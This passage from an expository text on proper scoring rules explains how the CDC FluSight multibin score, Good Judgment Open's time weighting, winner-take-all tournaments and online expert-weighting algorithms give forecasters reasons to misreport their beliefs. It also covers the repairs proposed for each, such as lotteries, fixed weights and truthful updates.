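Johannes Bracher, a statistician then at the University of Zurich, objected to the score in a letter to the journal that had published Reich and colleagues' paper. His *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2019) gives the full argument.

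Take any forecast and blur it by replacing the probability in each bin with the average over that bin and its d neighbours on each side. That average covers 2d + 1 bins, so the sum inside the multibin score is 2d + 1 times the blurred probability of the outcome. Taking logarithms gives

multibin score of a forecast = log score of the blurred forecast + ln(2d + 1)

(This assumes that the forecast leaves the d bins at each end of the range empty, which one can always arrange by adding bins.)

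The last term is the same whatever the forecaster reports, so the contest works as if CDC blurred every forecast and then applied the ordinary log score. Since the log score is strictly proper, a forecaster gets her highest expected score when the blurred version of her report matches her belief. She therefore has to report a forecast sharper than her belief, so that the blurring turns it into what she believes. If she reports her belief itself, CDC in effect scores her on a vaguer forecast.

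Bracher's simplest example concerns the peak week, where d = 1. Suppose a forecaster gives weeks 3, 4 and 5 each a one-in-three chance of being the peak. If she reports this, she scores 0 for a peak in week 4, but only ln(2/3), or −0.41, for a peak in week 3 or week 5, because a third of her probability is then two weeks away. Her expected score is −0.270. If she claims to be certain of week 4, she scores 0 in all three cases, so the false report never scores lower than the honest one. A health department reading the false report can't tell that she gives week 4 only a one-in-three chance.

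The best report can also leave out the likeliest week. In another of Bracher's examples, a forecaster gives week 4 a one-in-three chance and the two weeks on either side of it one in six each:

| | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Best report | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Best report after blurring | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

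Her best report has two spikes, one on each side of week 4, and puts no probability on week 4 itself. If the outcome is week 4, she still gets credit for the probability in both spikes. This report raises her expected score from −0.637 to −0.462.

Sometimes no report, once blurred, matches what the forecaster believes. With d = 1, a blurred forecast can't give any single week more than a third of the probability, so it can't match the beliefs of a forecaster who gives week 2 a 60% chance and spreads the rest over weeks 3 to 6. Bracher found this forecaster's best report numerically. It puts about 91% on week 3, 9% on week 5 and nothing on week 2, and raises the forecaster's expected score from −0.417 to −0.256.

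The logarithm does limit the exaggeration. In the air-pressure test, the score without a logarithm favoured forecasts that were almost a single spike. A FluSight team that submitted such a forecast would score very badly whenever the outcome fell outside the tolerance around its spike, so it does better to spread a few spikes across the range it considers possible.

In Brehmer and Gneiting's repair, the scorer exaggerates the forecast on the forecaster's behalf. If some report blurs into exactly the forecaster's belief, the scorer finds that report and blurs it, which gives back her original belief. The repaired score is then the ordinary log score plus a constant.

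### A test on real forecasts

To see whether this matters in practice, Bracher took the national forecasts that a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory submitted in 2016–17. In Reich and colleagues' comparison of 22 models over seven seasons, the team's model was the best single model for predicting the start of the season and the timing and size of its peak. Its average skill on these targets was 0.36, compared with 0.14 for a forecast based only on past seasons.

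Bracher treated each submitted forecast as the team's belief, calculated the report with the highest expected multibin score under that belief, and scored both versions against what happened. The calculation uses nothing except the forecast, so the team could have done it before submitting. The optimised forecasts scored better on all seven targets:

| Target | Original forecasts | Optimised forecasts |
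|---|---|---|
| 1 week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| 2 weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| 3 weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| 4 weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Start of season | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Peak percentage | −0.62 | −0.59 |

The average gain of about 0.06 raises a team's skill by about 6%, which adds about 0.02 to a skill of 0.35. Reich and colleagues compared the three best statistical models with the three best models that simulate how the disease spreads, and the two groups differed in skill by 0.02 or less on five of the seven targets. The two analyses cover different seasons and regions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that hedging could raise skill about as much as a real difference in method.

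The optimised forecasts would be hard to use. Forecasts of the percentage one week ahead consist of separate spikes with gaps between them, as if 2.5% and 3.5% were plausible but 3.0% were impossible. In one forecast for the start of the season, optimising moved the most likely week by one week.

Bracher's test covers one team in one season, and it shows only what a team could have gained. Bracher strongly doubts that any participant deliberately gamed the score. It is more plausible that teams did so without noticing. Forecasters often choose the model settings that would have scored best on past seasons. If one of those settings controls the width of the forecast and the team uses the multibin score to choose it, the team will tend to pick a width that is too narrow, as happened in the air-pressure test.

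At least one team tried to avoid this. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018) combined several models into one forecast and chose the weights with the ordinary log score, partly because it is proper, even though the contest used the multibin version. This doesn't seem to have hurt the team much, since an ensemble from the same group at Carnegie Mellon University had the highest average score of the 22 models that Reich and colleagues compared.

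### The reply

Reich and several co-authors, including Matthew Biggerstaff and Michael Johansson of the CDC, answered in *Reply to Bracher: Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability* (2019).

Interpretability matters in this contest because CDC runs FluSight partly to get health officials to use forecasts, and officials are more likely to trust a number they understand. An official might ask how likely a forecast is to be within half a percentage point. The probability of hitting one particular bin is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on how narrow the organisers made the bins. If they cut each bin into ten, every team's log score would fall sharply, though the forecasts would be no worse.

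But the number is easy to interpret only if the forecasts are honest. If a team has optimised its report for the score, a skill of 0.8 doesn't mean the team believed there was an 80% chance of landing in the range. A contest can also rank teams by a different number from the one it shows officials. Bracher suggested scoring with a proper rule such as the log score and publishing something easier to read alongside it. As long as teams aren't rewarded for the easier number, they have no reason to distort their forecasts to improve it.

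The disagreement didn't last long. Reich and Evan Ray, another author of the reply, later joined Bracher and Tilmann Gneiting in writing a guide to scoring epidemic forecasts, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021). They say that the multibin score is easier for practitioners to interpret but has the disadvantage of being improper.

### What replaced it

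The CDC last used the multibin score in the 2018–19 season. From 2019–20 it counted only the probability assigned to the correct bin. In *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* (2021), Turtle, Riley and colleagues, several of whom had taken part in the contest, attribute the change to Bracher's letter and the reply.

Bracher and colleagues point out that the new log score still wasn't quite proper, because no forecast could score below −10. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* reports that CDC kept this floor so that one outcome with zero probability wouldn't ruin a team's average. A forecaster who thinks a bin has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance can raise her expected score by reporting zero for it and moving the probability to likelier bins, because the floor limits what she loses if she is wrong.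 With the contest's 131 bins for percentages, this adds less than 0.01 to her expected score, so it matters far less than the tolerance did.

FluSight returned in 2021–22 with a new target and a new score. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that teams predicted weekly hospital admissions for influenza and that the evaluation used the weighted interval score, where lower is better.

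For this score, a team states a median and several ranges instead of filling in bins. An 80% range, for example, should have a 10% chance of being too low and a 10% chance of being too high. In general, a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α has the loss

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the range, if it falls outside)

Suppose a team's 80% range is 100 to 200 admissions, so α = 0.2. If there are 150 admissions, the loss is the width of the range, 100. If there are 230, the range misses by 30, which adds a penalty of 10 × 30 and brings the loss to 400. Raising the top of the range by one admission adds 1 to the width but reduces the penalty by 10 if the outcome is above the new top. As with pinball loss, the team therefore minimizes its expected loss by setting the top at the 90% quantile it actually believes.

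The weighted interval score multiplies each range's loss by α/2, adds half the absolute error of the median, and divides the total by the number of ranges plus one half. Bracher and colleagues describe a version for Covid-19 forecasts with eleven ranges, from 10% to 98%. The score equals twice the average pinball loss over the median and the ends of all the ranges. It is proper because each expected pinball loss is lowest at the true quantile. It isn't strictly proper for whole distributions, because it doesn't depend on how a team spreads its probability between the quantiles it reports.

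The weighted interval score also gives credit for near misses, which is much of what CDC had wanted from the tolerance. Its loss grows with the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which the log score does not measure. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds, one centred on 60 and the other, slightly narrower, on 80, when the number needed is 190. The forecast centred on 60 gets the better log score, because its wider spread makes 190 a little less improbable. The forecast centred on 80 gets the better weighted interval score, with a loss of 88.9 against 105.3 (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, *Correction*, 2022). A hospital that had prepared for the top 5% of cases would have had 128 beds under the forecast centred on 80 and 118 under the other.

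The way CDC combines these scores can bring back an incentive to gamble. According to its *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, CDC first takes the logarithm of the admissions so that large states don't dominate. This is harmless because the logarithm of a 90% quantile is the 90% quantile of the logarithm. But CDC then compares each model with a simple baseline using the geometric mean of the scores, to be fair to teams that didn't forecast every place. Bracher and colleagues note that adding or averaging proper scores keeps them proper. A geometric mean doesn't have that guarantee. Losses of 0.4 and 0.4 have a geometric mean of 0.4, while losses of 0.1 and 0.9 have a geometric mean of 0.3, even though their ordinary average is worse. As with the square root in the Brier Index, a team can gain by accepting some bad results for a chance at a nearly perfect one.

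*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 review of the contest by CDC staff, evaluates forecasts with the log score, converted to skill, for the 2014–15 to 2019–20 seasons, and with the relative weighted interval score, after a log transformation, for 2021–22 to 2024–25. Because the units and targets differ, the scores can be used to compare kinds of model within each period, but not to tell whether influenza forecasts improved from one period to the next. Statistical models generally beat the alternatives in the earlier period but had no consistent lead in the later one. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, and the relationship was statistically significant in four seasons. The CDC ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, was among the best every year.

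## Forecasting platforms and winner-take-all tournaments

FluSight teams submit a new forecast every week. On a public forecasting site, people can join a question when they like and change their probability every day until it closes, so the site has to decide how much each day counts. The site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, but the way it weights the days makes the overall score improper.

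### Questions that end early

According to Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the site computes a Brier score for each day a forecaster had a forecast standing and averages these scores. It then subtracts the crowd's median score for those days and multiplies the difference by her participation rate, the share of possible days on which she had a forecast. Subtracting the crowd's score hardly affects her incentives, since she has almost no control over it, but multiplying by the participation rate distorts them.

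On a question such as whether a prime minister will leave office before the end of the year, an early forecast counts much more if the answer turns out to be yes than if it turns out to be no. If the prime minister resigns after two weeks, the question closes and those two weeks are its entire duration. If the prime minister stays, the same two weeks are a small part of a long question.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that this makes the score improper. In their example, a question can run for a year. There is a 10% chance that the event happens two weeks in, and otherwise it never happens. A forecaster reports q for the first two weeks and 0 from then on. If the event happens, her loss is (1 − q)². If it doesn't, she loses q² for 2 weeks out of 52 and nothing for the other 50. Her expected loss is

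L(q) = 0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²

which is lowest at q = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74%. By reporting 74% when she believes 10%, she cuts her expected loss from 0.081 to 0.026.

More generally, if she believes the probability is p and the early stretch is a fraction w of the question's full length, her best report is

q = p / (p + (1 − p)w)

As w shrinks, this approaches 100%, however small p is. For a 1% belief and a stretch of one day in two years, it gives about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% for this case, apparently because they entered 1 instead of 0.01.)

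The distortion is much smaller when the risk is spread evenly over time. In another of their examples, an event has a 25% chance of happening on each day of a short question. Pushing the forecasts towards 0% or 100%, known as "extremizing", improves the expected score only from 0.193 to 0.182. Even a gain that small could matter, because the Good Judgment Project, the research team behind the company, won a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence agency IARPA partly by extremizing the crowd's average forecast. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that an improper score made this technique look better than it was, though they guess the effect was small.

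Good Judgment replied that it had pointed out the flaw to IARPA during the tournament, but that the other participants had voted not to correct it. The company also said that its professional superforecasters use a separate platform with a proper score.

There is little evidence on whether forecasters on the public site respond to the incentive. Sempere and Lawsen give one example, a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office before 23 April 2021, where the crowd's early probabilities look too high. They don't think anyone inflated the probabilities deliberately, and a crowd can overestimate the chance of a resignation for other reasons.

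The solution is to set each day's weight in advance by dividing by the question's scheduled length instead of its actual length. Each day then works like a separate question with its own Brier score. In the example, the first two weeks count for 2/52 whatever happens, and the expected loss is (2/52) × [0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9q²], which is lowest at q = 10%.

Metaculus, another large forecasting site, announced in *New scoring system* (2016) that it had fixed "a concern with how early resolutions are treated". It now gives forecasters a score of zero for every day between an early resolution and the scheduled close. This makes the scoring less popular, because someone who correctly predicts an early event earns very little. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* has an entry titled "Why did I get a small score when I was right?"

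Good Judgment Open doesn't seem to have made this change. Its FAQ, last updated in June 2024, still describes multiplying by the participation rate, and questions about whether something will happen "before" a date still generally close once it happens. Nothing in the FAQ suggests that the remaining days count as possible days. Another site that Sempere and Lawsen criticised, CSET-Foretell, became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed. Its final standings rank 3,433 forecasters by relative Brier score.

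Fixed weights can't help if a forecaster doesn't expect to care about the score later. A forecaster in Foretell's top 1% commented on a four-year question about antitrust lawsuits that a yes resolution would earn a lot of points soon, while a no resolution would come only years later, when "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

Even with a proper score for each question, most tournaments rank people by their totals and reward only those at the top, which can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters compete on one event and the better Brier score wins. One believes the chance is 80% and knows that her rival will report 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen,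 which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins whenever the event happens, so she thinks her chance of winning rises to 80%, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.1825.

In a winner-take-all tournament, a forecaster can gain by exaggerating even if she doesn't know exactly what her rivals will report. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event whose true probability is 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice has the best forecast, but she can't win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. If she reports 0% or 100% instead, she wins half the time.

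When a tournament has many entrants, the winner usually needs both skill and luck. A forecaster can make her score more variable by reporting probabilities more extreme than she believes. This lowers her average score but raises her chance of an exceptionally good one, which can help her when only first place wins a prize.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five questions about numerical quantities, 30 other participants and prizes for the top three. A forecaster who knew the true distribution of every outcome, and reported it, won a prize 13.5% of the time, not far above the 9.7% she would get in a random draw. She could raise this to 17.3% by misstating the spread of two of her five forecasts. The 13.5% and 17.3% figures each come from 5,000 simulated contests, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain. The benefit of distorting a single forecast was much smaller once the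 contest had about ten questions.

A second simulation had ten yes-or-no questions and 35 forecasters. Five were skilled but gambled: each took the question on which their forecast was closest to 50% and changed that forecast to 0% or 100% at random. These gamblers reached the top five most often. Ten equally skilled forecasters who never exaggerated reached it least often, behind even ten unskilled ones. These results depend on the mix of competitors that Sempere and Lawsen invented, and honest forecasters would do better in a contest with fewer gamblers.

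At least one winner has described using such a strategy. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, holds a yearly contest to predict US college basketball's championship tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which earned a prize. Witkowski and colleagues point out that the organisers of such a contest get distorted forecasts, and that entrants put effort into predicting each other that could have gone into predicting the games.

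Ranking forecasters also discourages them from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten Metaculus forecaster who began commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising that it was "better for me not to share".

### Drawing the winner by lottery

Replacing the Brier score with another proper score won't solve this problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative if the forecasts and outcomes determine the winner. If there is only one event and the rivals' reports are fixed, a forecaster's report can have only four results: she wins either way, only if the event happens, only if it doesn't, or never. There are infinitely many possible reports, so many of them must give her the same chance of winning.

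Their solution is to draw the winner at random, with better odds for better forecasts. The obvious method is to give each forecaster a chance proportional to her score, but this fails for the same reason as the Brier skill score. To turn scores into chances, the organiser has to divide by everyone's total, and the total depends on the outcome. Witkowski and colleagues add and subtract instead. In the Event Lotteries Forecasting mechanism (ELF), each of n forecasters wins with probability

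(1/n) × (1 + the others' average Brier score − her own Brier score)

These chances always add up to 1. The forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by minimising her expected Brier score, which she does by reporting her belief. In the example with a rival at 90%, she expects to win 50.5% of the time if she reports 80%, and 49.4% if she reports 95%. The method works with any proper loss that has an upper limit, so it doesn't work with log loss, which has none.

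The drawback is that nobody's chance can exceed 2/n. In a contest with 100 entrants, a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of the prize. With several events, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a lottery for each one:

1. After each event, the organiser computes everyone's Brier score and the chances given by the formula.
2. The organiser draws one forecaster at random according to those chances, who gets a point.
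3. After the last event, the forecaster with the most points wins the prize, and the organiser breaks ties at random.

(They call this version I-ELF. The rest of this section uses Frongillo and colleagues' name for it, ELF.) An extra point can only help a forecaster, so she reports honestly on every event to get the best possible chance in each lottery. The proof requires that she treat the events as independent, so that news about one would not change her mind about another. As the number of events grows, the probability that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1.

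The probability that the best forecaster wins may approach 1 very slowly. Frongillo and colleagues consider one perfect forecaster among n − 1 who are always wrong. She gets each point with probability 2/n, and each of the others gets it with probability slightly under 1/n. With hundreds of rivals, one of them is likely to beat her by luck unless there are many events. They prove that the number of events needed is Θ(n log n), meaning it grows in proportion to n log n.

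Frongillo and colleagues use Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest as an example, in which 442 entrants each gave probabilities for 2,278 possible games. Under their formula for large contests, ELF would need at least 670 events even in the extreme case of one perfect forecaster. It would need about 2.2 million events to guarantee, with 90% confidence, a winner whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best. Witkowski and colleagues' original analysis implied about 380 million. If everyone reported honestly, choosing the forecaster with the best total score would need only about 1,700.

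The figure of 2,278 also overstates how many forecasts were scored, because it counts every possible pairing of 68 teams, and a knockout tournament among 68 teams has only 67 games. A margin of 0.1 is wide too. When ForecastBench introduced the Brier Index, superforecasters led the best AI systems by only 0.017.

Frongillo and colleagues' own proposal needs far fewer events. The organiser adds up each forecaster's Brier scores over the whole contest and draws a single winner, with chances proportional to

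e^(−η × total Brier score)

This is the same expression that an online algorithm uses to weight its experts, and η again controls how strongly the scores affect the result. If η is small, one event changes a forecaster's chance of winning by an amount nearly proportional to her Brier score on it, so her best report is close to her belief but not equal to it. For example, with η = 0.1 and many rivals who report 50%, a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting about 71%.

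Approximate truthfulness means that for any report too far from a forecaster's belief, some other report gives her a better chance of winning, whatever her rivals do. In exchange for this weaker guarantee, the number of events needed grows no faster than log n / ε², where n is the number of entrants and ε is the acceptable shortfall in accuracy. In the Kaggle example, ten times as many entrants would multiply ELF's requirement by about 14 and this one by about 1.4. No method can achieve a slower rate of growth, even with honest forecasters.

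The drawback is that a contest with few events picks its winner almost at random. Suppose that η is 0.1 and one of 442 entrants beats each of the others by 0.1 per event, which is a huge lead. She has a 0.4% chance of winning after 67 events, 50% after about 610, and 98% after 1,000. With a lead of 0.01 per event, she would have only a 2% chance after all 2,278 events. A larger η would improve her chances, but it would also give everyone more reason to exaggerate.

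Sempere and Lawsen also suggest lotteries, but see two practical limits to them. If good forecasts add too little to a person's chances of winning, she may not bother to work on them. And if she cares more about being known as the top scorer than about the money, she still has the old incentive under a lottery, unless the organisers keep the scores anonymous.

### Whether more events make contestants honest

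Most contests still give the prize to the entrant with the highest total score. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that under this rule, being roughly honest can fail to be an entrant's best strategy however many events there are, and that the best forecaster may be the one who misreports. Many organizers assume that having enough events prevents this.

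In their example, one forecaster knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a particular way, while her rivals know nothing and report 50% every time. If she honestly reports 90%, she has the best Brier score only when more than 70% of the events go the way she expects. If she reports 70%, more than 60% is enough. With 12 events, this raises her chance of winning from 97.4% to 99.6%. Her expected score is worse, but it varies less, which helps because she is already far ahead. Monroe and colleagues compare her to a basketball team that runs down the clock to protect a lead, while the team behind tries risky three-point shots.

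They prove that with at least 32 such events, reporting 70% is better for her than any report close to 90%, as long as her rivals stay close to 50%. So the contestants can't all be nearly honest while all playing their best strategies. But the gain from hedging becomes tiny. With 32 events, an honest report already wins more than 99.9% of the time, so a forecaster who values honesty even slightly might not hedge.

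For two contestants, Monroe and colleagues also give conditions under which both will be nearly truthful. Each must be sufficiently unsure what the other will report, the outcomes must be uncertain enough, and neither can be a clear favourite, which roughly means that each puts her own chance of winning between 20% and 80%. In a close contest, a slightly better score on one event raises her chance of winning by a nearly proportional amount, so she does best by aiming for a good expected score. The limit on how far any report can be from the contestant's belief is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes 16 times as many events.

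These conditions conflict, because more events tighten the limit but also let a small difference in skill build up into a safe lead, so that the contest is no longer close. Monroe and colleagues also expect the result to weaken with more than two contestants, because each must then beat the best of the others and again has a reason to gamble. They advise organisers to reveal less on the leaderboard during a contest, so that contestants don't learn that they are far ahead or behind.

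Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, given enough events, the traditional contest picks the best forecaster with high probability, even if the forecasts are distorted. That would make it useful to a company hiring forecasters, but not to a government that wants to use the probabilities.

### How Metaculus scores and rewards forecasters

Metaculus replaced its main scores in late 2023, and *Scores and medals* (Sylvain, 2023) explains why. Metaculus had long used log loss and kept it because one of its aims is to forecast unlikely events with large consequences. To prevent infinite losses, Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

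A site must also decide how to combine scores from people who answer different questions. Ranking them by average Brier score gives them a reason to avoid hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average of 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows the probability exactly. If the site adds up points instead, it can reward people for answering everything. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes complaints that Metaculus' old points, though proper, guaranteed a gain on many questions even to someone who was as wrong as possible. Sempere and Lawsen estimate that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the crowd.

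Metaculus now uses two scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with an even spread over the possible answers, and suits people who like to answer many questions. The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, times 100. This adjusts for difficulty, since everyone does worse on hard questions. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at first on many tournament questions to discourage copying.

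When Metaculus tried ranking people by their average Peer score, the leaders had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and nearly all the leaders had answered between 30 and 40. In the final version, anyone who answers fewer than 40 questions gets a score of zero for each missing one, so someone who averages +60 on five questions gets 60 × 5/40, or +7.5. Metaculus concedes that a strategic user may still skip questions that would lower her average.

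Metaculus awards medals to the top 5% of forecasters. Because medals reward rank, they bring back some of the incentive to gamble, which Metaculus reduces mainly by scoring forecasters over long periods. It considered medals based on three- and six-month periods but found that luck played too large a part.

Metaculus doesn't limit tournament prizes to the top places. Since March 2024, a forecaster's share of the prize pool has been proportional to the square of her total Peer score, and she gets nothing if the total is negative. Squaring the score encourages forecasters to answer every question and to answer early. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions.

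Squaring the total also rewards risk, because a total of 200 earns four times as much as a total of 100. The size of this effect depends on how much the forecaster expects to score on her other questions. Suppose she believes an event has a 70% chance, everyone else says 50%, and the tournament is large enough that her own score barely changes the sum by which Metaculus divides the prize pool. If she expects +1,000 from her other questions, her best report is about 72%. If she expects only +200, it is 99.9%, the highest the site allows. A wrong answer would then wipe out her total, but her prize can't fall below zero.

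## Online algorithms whose experts want more weight

An online algorithm that combines experts' forecasts moves weight towards those with low losses, so it ranks the experts after every outcome, whereas a forecasting contest stops ranking people once someone has won. Experts who are people or companies may want that weight. The polling site FiveThirtyEight, for example, gave pollsters with better records more influence over its predictions and published its ratings, and a pollster with a poor rating could lose business. The usual regret guarantees don't help much here, because they compare the algorithm with what the experts reported, which may be worse than what they believed.

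### A weight update is a scoring rule

*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) adds one step to the usual protocol. Each expert forms a belief p about a yes-or-no event, then chooses a report q, which may differ from p. After the outcome, the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by a number that depends only on that expert's report and the outcome. Each expert chooses the report that maximises her expected weight. The algorithm's benchmark is the best expert's true loss, which is the loss she would have incurred by reporting her beliefs.

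Their starting point is the weighted majority algorithm. An expert who reports 70% puts 70% of her weight behind "yes" and 30% behind "no", and the algorithm predicts whichever answer has more weight. In the randomised version, it predicts "yes" with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind "yes". Both versions usually apply the update

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × loss)

where the learning rate η is between 0 and ½. An expert can't change her old weight or η when she reports, so she maximises her expected new weight by minimising her expected loss. The multiplier therefore works as a scoring rule in which higher is better. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that an update is truthful exactly when its multiplier is a proper scoring rule. The same condition protects against collusion, since a group that wants to maximise its total expected weight can do no better than to have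 every member report honestly.

With squared error, an expert who believes the probability is p minimizes her expected loss by reporting q = p. That report also maximizes her expected new weight, so the standard algorithm needs no change to encourage honest reports.

Absolute error doesn't encourage honest reports, because experts do best by reporting 0% or 100%. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's example, two experts have equal weight. One believes the chance of "yes" is 49%, and the other is certain of "yes". Their average belief is 74.5%, but the expert at 49% reports 0%, so the algorithm receives one vote for each answer and has to break a tie. FiveThirtyEight's pollster ratings at the time relied mainly on absolute error.

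A proper loss doesn't guarantee honest reports if the update transforms the loss. Under log loss with η = 1, the exponential update multiplies an expert's weight by the probability she gave to the actual outcome. This probability is 1 minus her absolute error, so she again maximises her expected weight by reporting 0% or 100%. The exponential update distorts reports less with squared error. At η = 0.5, an expert who believes the probability is 70% maximises her expected weight by reporting about 75%.

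### What absolute error costs

If all the experts are honest, the weighted majority algorithm's total absolute error over a long run is at most about twice that of the best expert. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor. Suppose one expert always says 0%, another always says 100%, and every outcome is the opposite of the algorithm's prediction. The algorithm is wrong every day, but the better expert is wrong on at most half of the days. Randomising reduces the factor to about 1, so the average regret per day tends to zero.

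When the experts want weight, the standard deterministic algorithm can lose four times as much as the best expert. Suppose the two streams of reports are the same as before, but whoever is right on a given day was certain, and whoever is wrong thought the wrong answer only slightly more likely than not. Over 100 days the algorithm loses 100. The better expert is wrong on at most 50 days and truly loses about a half on each, so her total is at most about 25. Her reports left out useful information she had about which days were doubtful.

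Roughgarden and Schrijvers improve on this by replacing the multiplier with one built from the spherical score, which is strictly proper. Their deterministic algorithm's loss is at most 2 + √2 (about 3.41) times the best expert's, apart from a term that becomes negligible over time. The proof tracks the experts' total weight. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, at least half the weight is on the wrong answer, and the total shrinks by a fraction of at least η(2 − √2)/2. A single expert's weight is multiplied by about 1 − η for each unit of its true loss. Since no expert's weight can exceed the total, the algorithm makes at most 2/(2 − √2) = 2 + √2 mistakes per unit of the best expert's loss, apart from the same negligible term.

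The randomised algorithm uses the Brier score and has a factor of 2.62. It predicts the weighted average of the reports, but rounds anything below 38.2% to 0% and anything above 61.8% to 100%. It rounds because the Brier score barely penalises small errors. If every expert says 95% and the event happens, the absolute error is 0.05 but the squared error is 0.0025. Without rounding, the algorithm could accumulate many small losses while the weights hardly changed.

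| Algorithm under absolute error | Experts | Long-run loss relative to the best expert's true loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, standard update | honest | at most 2 |
| Deterministic, standard update | want weight | 4 or more in the worst case |
| Deterministic, spherical score | want weight | at most 3.41 |
| Randomised, standard update | honest | at most 1 |
| Randomised, Brier score with rounding | want weight | at most 2.62 |

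### Why the regret can't vanish

No algorithm of this kind can get the factor down to 1 under absolute error, because a truthful update has to reward something other than low absolute error. An expert who always says 50% has an average absolute error of a half, and so does one who says 0% or 100% and is right half the time. But a strictly proper score must make someone who believes 50% prefer to report 50%. If the score is also symmetric, it must on average leave the first expert with more weight.

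The proof uses this extra weight to make the algorithm err. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cleo start with equal weights under the squared-error update, with a small η. For eight days Ann says 50%, Ben says 0% and Cleo says 100%, and every outcome contradicts the algorithm. Ben and Cleo are each wrong four times and Ann is off by half every day, so all three have a total absolute error of 4. Ann's weight has fallen by about 2η and Ben's by about 4η. On the ninth day Ann says 100%, Ben says 0%, Cleo says 50%, and the answer is "no". The algorithm follows Ann because she has more weight than Ben and Cleo's 50% favours neither answer. Its total absolute error is now 9 and Ben's is 4, a ratio of 2.25.

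Lengthening both stages in proportion, to eight million days and one million, leaves the ratio unchanged, so the regret keeps growing with the number of days. Randomising doesn't prevent this, because at least half of the weight is behind the wrong answer every day, and a randomised algorithm therefore expects to lose at least 4.5 for every 4 that Ben loses. For the spherical score, the same construction gives a ratio of at least 2.2 for a deterministic algorithm.

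Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that, under one condition, an algorithm can't do better by tolerating dishonest reports. Each belief must have a single best report, and that report must either change continuously with the belief or fail to rise strictly with it. If it fails to rise strictly, some different beliefs lead to the same report or to reports in the wrong order, and the result follows from an example like the one with a factor of four. If it rises continuously, the expert's distortion and the algorithm's update together amount to a proper score of her belief, and the result follows from a version of the nine-day argument. The result doesn't cover best reports that always rise but sometimes jump, or algorithms whose updates compare experts with one another.

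These are worst cases, and the truthful updates did much better in simulations. Roughgarden and Schrijvers simulated ten experts who drifted between a well-informed state and a misinformed one. The randomised algorithms with truthful updates had losses about 2% above the best expert's after 10,000 rounds and about 0.3% above after 200,000. The standard absolute-error update led the experts to report only 0% or 100%, and its loss was still 14% above the best expert's after 200,000 rounds. The three truthful updates performed about equally well, which suggests that honest reports matter more than the choice of proper score. It probably also helped that nobody had chosen the outcomes to defeat the algorithm.

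### When experts care about their share

In the model so far, an expert benefits when her weight rises, even if everyone else's rises by more. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) argue in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that reputation is relative. Many algorithms divide each weight by the total and use the result as the probability of following that expert. Doubling all the weights changes none of these probabilities, so it shouldn't make any expert better off. Freeman and colleagues therefore assume that an expert wants to maximise the probability that the algorithm follows her in the next round.

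If experts want more weight, the standard update can reward them for misreporting their beliefs, even with squared error. The update divides by the total weight, which depends on the outcome, and this makes an expert care more about one outcome than the other. The Brier skill score has the same flaw because it divides by a baseline's score.

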